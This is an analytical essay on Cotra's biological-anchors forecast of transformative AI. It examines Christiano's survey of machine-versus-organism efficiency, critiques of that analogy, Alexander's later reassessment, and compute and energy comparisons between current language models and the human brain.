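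Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used a central estimate of about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and about 10^16 for a transformative model. The model's figure is for each "subjective second", the time in which it does as much thinking as a person does in one second. She was very unsure of it and allowed about 3 OOM of error on either side. Four of her six hypotheses used this distribution, with the formula

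training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, H is the length of one training example in subjective seconds, and K × P^α is the number of examples, which grows with the number of adjustable parameters, P. In the three hypotheses based on existing neural networks, to which Cotra gave the most weight, she assumed that P is about a thirtieth of F, so a larger F increases both the computation per example and the number of examples. She estimated that a model that takes 1 OOM more computation to run would take about 2 OOM more to train. The genome hypothesis instead sets P by the size of the human genome, regardless of F, so 1 OOM more computation to run the model adds only 1 OOM to its training.

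Under the neural network hypotheses, the penalty therefore delays transformative AI by 3.6 years if computation grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra's model implied, and by just under two years at the actual growth rate of 10.7-fold a year. If she had adopted 2.5 orders of magnitude, the middle of Christiano's headline range, the date would have been another 5.4 years later at the first rate or 2.9 years later at the second.

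Christiano's manufacturing figures entered through the hypothesis that training a transformative model resembles a human lifetime of learning. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this by about 3 OOM, an amount she called somewhat arbitrary. She had four reasons:

- Existing models already needed far more data than a person sees. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, learned from about 100 lifetimes of reading.
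- An inefficient model costs more to run and also has more parameters to train.
- Evolution may have given babies useful expectations, for instance about faces and language, that a machine would have to learn.
- Training seemed to her more like manufacturing an organ than like running one, and Christiano had found larger gaps in manufacturing.

She reported his gaps as 1 to 3 orders of magnitude for energy use and 3 to 5 for manufacturing. For manufacturing, his headline figures add up to 4 to 7, but the rows of his table show 2 to 4.

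Cotra's assumption that running an early transformative model would take ten times as much computation as the brain was a compromise between two rough comparisons. One was the survey, and the other, as Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors* (2022), was between AI systems and animals of similar computing capacity. For example, DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and she judged the two about equally impressive. Alexander did not see how to make that judgment, since their abilities are so different.

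### The inference, step by step

Spelled out, the argument from the survey to AI runs as follows:

1. Christiano's technologies fairly represent how machines compare with organisms when they first do the same job.
2. The gap is about the same in every field, so it should apply to intelligence.
3. A gap in energy carries over to computation, so a machine that needs 100 times as much energy also needs 100 times as many FLOP.
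4. Therefore the first transformative AI will need a good deal more computation than the brain.

Cotra discounted the conclusion by settling on 1 OOM, but any penalty taken from the survey depends on all three premises.

### Is the sample representative?

Christiano mostly compared organisms with machines on sale in 2018, whereas a forecaster wants to know about the first machine to do a job. This could bias the survey in either direction. The Jarvik-7 of 1982 used about 100 times as much energy as a heart, and later pumps closed the gap, so a table of first machines would have made artificial hearts look less efficient. It would have shown a smaller lead for solar cells over plants, since the 1954 cell only equalled the best plants. Christiano did include some early figures in short notes on history (he thought that solar panels became practical in the 1960s at about 100 times their 2018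 price), but he didn't use them in the table.

The first machines in other fields don't support the headline claim either. The Wright Flyer was three to five times less efficient than a godwit, and Newcomen's engine was 12 to 20 times less efficient than a horse over a whole day. Few first machines with known energy use were 100 or more times less efficient than a good organism at the same job.

Christiano acknowledged that his sample was not representative and that it is hard to say what a representative one would be. Its nine rows cover seven technologies, two of which are artificial organs. The only liver function it includes is making fat, and it leaves out reproduction, which he thought particularly challenging. These omissions make machines look better. He also left out ships, engines and microphones, at least some of which compare well with animals.

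### Is the gap the same in every field?

The most useful criticism of this premise comes from a defender of Cotra's method, in a late-2025 forum discussion titled *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The commenter, a researcher who had worked at an AI safety centre that Open Philanthropy funded, called it "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense". The commenter was worried by the claim that the gap between natural and artificial designs is roughly constant across fields at any given time. No obvious mechanism would keep the gap constant, and the evidence for the claim was eight pages by Christiano.

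The commenter would believe it more if someone did the following:

- specified which measures the claim covers, since it can't be all of them
- explained how to apply it to AI, for instance why one should compare the size of a brain with the size of a neural network, and not the computation that each spends on learning
- replaced the roughest estimates and added more technologies
- repeated the survey for machines of 2000 or 1950, to see whether the gap was similar then
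- worked out a theory that predicts a constant gap

These comparisons depend heavily on the choice of measure. A Boeing 747 is three times better than a monarch butterfly on one reasonable measure and 170 million times worse on another.

The claim also fits poorly with rates of progress. If the gap were the same in every field at every date, all fields would have to improve at similar rates. Engines, aeroplanes and solar cells did, at about 2 to 3% a year over long periods. But Christiano himself estimated that computer chips improve tenfold every five years, or 58% a year. At that rate, the chip's gap was about 5.5 OOM in 1998, compared with 1.5 in 2018. He also saw little progress in cameras between 2003 and 2008. Gaps that close at such different speeds can't stay equal, so any agreement in 2018 would be partly a coincidence.

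In the commenter's tentative theory, evolution and human engineering both search for designs, and each covers some fraction of the possibilities. If both are far from the best possible design, the gap between their results might depend mostly on how much each has searched, and hardly at all on the field.

This theory fails where a physical limit is close. A record silicon solar cell reaches 27.8% efficiency against a limit of 29.4%, and a dolphin's tail puts about 80% of its power to use, so nothing could be much more efficient than either. The theory may fit computation better, because nobody knows the fewest FLOP that could match a person's thinking, and the brain may use far more than that. For the same reason, early transformative AI could be much more or much less efficient than the brain.

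### From joules to FLOP

The energy that a machine uses to do a piece of thinking is the number of FLOP it performs times the energy it spends on each one. In orders of magnitude, the two gaps add up:

gap in FLOP = gap in energy − gap in energy per FLOP

If Christiano's headline figure holds for AI, the first human-level system would use 2 to 3 OOM more energy than a brain. He estimated that chips use about 1.5 OOM more energy per FLOP, so the system would need 0.5 to 1.5 OOM more FLOP than the brain. The middle of that range matches Cotra's 1 OOM. With the corrected average energy gap of about 0.5 OOM, the same subtraction gives −1 OOM, meaning the first human-level AI would need a tenth of the brain's computation. So corrections to a few rough estimates about kidneys, cameras and robots determine whether this method predicts that AI will need more or less computation than the brain.

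This calculation assumes that the total energy gap for AI will look like the gap for other machines, which there is little reason to expect. A comment on *A review of the Bio Anchors report* points out that evolution was under much stronger pressure to save energy than the makers of transformative AI will be, but that the same isn't true of computation. An animal gained nothing directly from performing fewer operations if each one used little energy. The brain might therefore use a great many low-energy operations where a chip would do better with fewer operations that each use more energy.

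Jacob Cannell's claim that the brain is close to several physical limits is consistent with this, because a designer who cannot make each operation more efficient can still look for a program that needs fewer operations.

### Was weak evidence better than none?

The commenter defended Cotra's approach as a flawed way of predicting when AI will arrive, but better than the alternatives. In 2020 most people assumed that human-level AI was very far off, and few arguments were based on anything measurable. The usual objection to Cotra was that engineers don't copy nature's mechanisms. The survey gave her defenders an answer, because it applied the same style of reasoning to cases where the result was known, and the reasoning roughly worked.

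In his 2022 review, Alexander set out the objection that an AI algorithm need not be about as efficient as the brain's. Cars don't have leg muscles and aeroplanes don't flap. Telescopes form images much as eyes do, but their performance differs by so many orders of magnitude that he saw no point in comparing them. The survey still partly persuaded him. He reasoned that if natural and artificial designs usually come within a few orders of magnitude of each other, and if more computation reliably brings progress, then Cotra's report deserves some weight. He wrote that he did "not make an update of literally zero upon reading it".

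Another participant in the 2025 discussion replied that even the best available argument can deserve very little weight. People can always find a crazy argument for any date, so finding one is hardly evidence for that date.

The disagreement is about how large an error to expect from the analogy. Suppose a forecaster starts with no idea whether AI will need more or less computation than a brain, with a best guess of no difference and a standard deviation of 3 OOM. The survey then suggests that AI will be 2.5 OOM worse. If the errors follow bell curves and s is the standard deviation of the analogy's error, the new best guess is

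2.5 × 3² / (3² + s²)

With s = 1, the forecaster should expect AI to be 2.25 OOM less efficient than the brain. With s = 3, which treats the analogy as usually right to within a factor of a thousand, the expected gap is 1.25 OOM, close to Cotra's 1 OOM. With s = 10, which treats the analogy as close to noise, the gap is 0.2 OOM, and the forecaster should ignore the analogy. The problems with each premise suggest an s of at least 3.

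Karnofsky called Cotra's forecast, with caveats, the most informative one he knew for transformative AI. Daniel Kokotajlo gives the brain's efficiency almost no weight, but he praised the structure of her model, which separates the computation needed from the growth in spending, hardware and algorithms. He reportedly replaced the biological figures with his own estimates.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the method altogether. As Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky didn't trust the anchors and expected new methods to make any such calculation obsolete. If existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably discover better ones before then. This argument applies whether the penalty is 1 OOM or 3, because a new method would change the computation needed by an unknown amount.

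### What went wrong with the forecast

In his 2026 reassessment, Alexander judged that the biological part of Cotra's model had done reasonably well. Her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing every anchor except a brain-sized model that plans over hours to days barely changes her forecast.

The large error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on one study, which found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that nobody has reached yet. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the simple gains.

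By Alexander's count, effective computation had to grow by about 12 orders of magnitude. This takes 21.6 years at the growth rate Cotra's model implied and 11.7 years at the actual rate. Misjudging growth therefore shifted the forecast by about ten years, while the penalty of one order of magnitude shifted it by two to four years at most.

David Schneider-Joseph made a more basic objection, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. He wrote that Cotra had estimated algorithms to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take 1, from evidence such as dialysis machines, solar panels and the V100. Most of this evidence, he argued, had little to do with the machine learning algorithms of 2020 and would have given a very similar estimate 20 years earlier or later. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

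The 2.5 matches the middle of Christiano's headline range, not the 1 OOM that Cotra used for running a model, so it probably describes the survey's result before she weighed it against the animal comparisons. Schneider-Joseph's point holds for either number. Twenty years of progress cuts the computation needed for a task about 190-fold at 30% a year and about 3.5-billion-fold at 200% a year, so an estimate of the state of algorithms that is the same in 2000, 2020 and 2040 must be badly wrong in at least two of those years.

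One could reply that the penalty applies to the first transformative AI whenever it arrives, not to 2020, because the survey compares working machines with organisms. The penalty would then already account for any algorithmic progress made before that date. Cotra instead applied the penalty to 2020 and let further progress reduce the required computation each year. If the penalty applies on arrival, better algorithms would hardly bring the date forward, because the first successful system would need 10^16 FLOP per subjective second anyway. Neither reading is attractive, and the survey doesn't show which is right.

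A LessWrong user replied that Alexander had been too kind. The user defended rough estimates in general. Multiplying five guesses that are each off by about a factor of two typically gives an answer off by a factor of between four and five, because the errors partly cancel. But this works only if every guess has some connection to the quantity it stands for. If one doesn't, careful work on the other four won't help. The user was criticizing Cotra's anchor for the computation done by all animals during evolution, most of which took place in nematode worms. The criticism applies equally to a penalty based on dialysis machines.

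According to the same reply, AI had undergone the kind of shift that Yudkowsky predicted, when developers found that models improve if they reason for longer before answering. Alexander thought this shift was too small to explain the forecast's error. Yudkowsky answered that he had always meant changes of about this size, well within existing deep learning.

### Evidence from today's models

To estimate how much computation it takes to run a capable AI system, forecasters can now examine existing systems, and this evidence outweighs analogies with kidneys and cameras.

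A language model performs roughly two FLOP per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, from the same year, has 671 billion but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. At four tokens a second, about as fast as a person reads, Llama needs about 3×10^12 FLOP/s and DeepSeek-V3 about 3×10^11. These are about 300 and 3,000 times less than Cotra's central estimate for the brain. Companies don't publish the size of their best models, but even one ten times as large as Llama would need about 30 times less than that estimate.

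In 2020, Cotra thought it quite unlikely that a transformative model could run on 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, because this would make human designs much more efficient than the brain and seemed inconsistent with "evidence from other technological domains". The analogy therefore suggested that models as small as those that now write much of the world's software would not be transformative.

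An earlier, much smaller test gave a result in the same direction. *How does bee learning compare with machine learning* compared bees with AI models at sorting images into new categories after seeing a few examples. Taken at face value, the result implied that a transformative model would need about 1,000 times less computation than a human brain. A newsletter writer who reviewed it thought the comparison was biased towards the models, and made a wild guess of 20 times less instead. One reason for caution is that the models were trained only for this task, while a bee also has to fly, feed and find its way home.

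Several things could shrink the lead of today's models:

- They may not yet be transformative, and the first system that is could be much larger.
- The brain's figure is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. If the brain really does 10^13 FLOP/s, much of the lead disappears.
- The brain also sees, balances and moves the body while it reads.
- Models that reason at length write many tokens for each useful one.

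The last of these is easiest to check by counting whole tasks instead of words. By May 2026 METR, which measures AI systems by how long their tasks would take skilled people, estimated that one model could complete tasks of 16 hours or more with a 50% success rate. At Cotra's rate, a brain performs about 6×10^19 FLOP in 16 hours. A model that uses 10^12 FLOP per token matches this after 60 million tokens. Long runs can use millions of tokens, so the model may need perhaps a tenth of the brain's computation on such tasks, though a wasteful run could eliminate that advantage.

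The comparison is closer on energy. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) argues that efficiency depends on output as well as power, and objects to the common claim that brains are more efficient because they draw tens of watts while an H100 chip draws hundreds. A person who types a word a second uses about 20 joules of brain energy per word. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 700 watts, so at a third of its top speed it needs 2 to 3 joules per word to run a model the size of Llama. The chip uses about 35 times as much energy per FLOP as the brain, but the model uses less energy per word because it does much less computation. Ten words of hidden reasoning for each word of the answer would cancel this advantage.

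The models are clearly less efficient than the brain at learning, however. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2×10^25 FLOP and GPT-5 at about 5×10^25, or 20 and 50 times the computation a brain does in a lifetime. So far, Cotra's upward shift of 3 OOM for learning looks more reasonable than her penalty on running. A comment on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* argues that training should be compared with learning within one lifetime, and by that standard the brain is still well ahead. But a company can run many copies of a trained model, while a brain's learning serves one person. Spread over a million copies, GPT-5's training comes to 5×10^19 FLOP each, 20,000 times less than a brain's lifetime computation.

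Early transformative AI might still use more computation than a brain because computation is cheap. Another comment in the same discussion points out that the electricity for an inefficient AI would cost less per hour than the minimum wage. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour, and in 2025 companies could rent one for roughly $2 to $3 an hour. Ten of them, enough for Cotra's 10^16 FLOP/s, cost $20 to $30 an hour, about as much as many office workers earn. If longer reasoning gives better results, developers have good reason to spend that much, just as colliery owners burned coal in Newcomen's engines without worrying about the waste.
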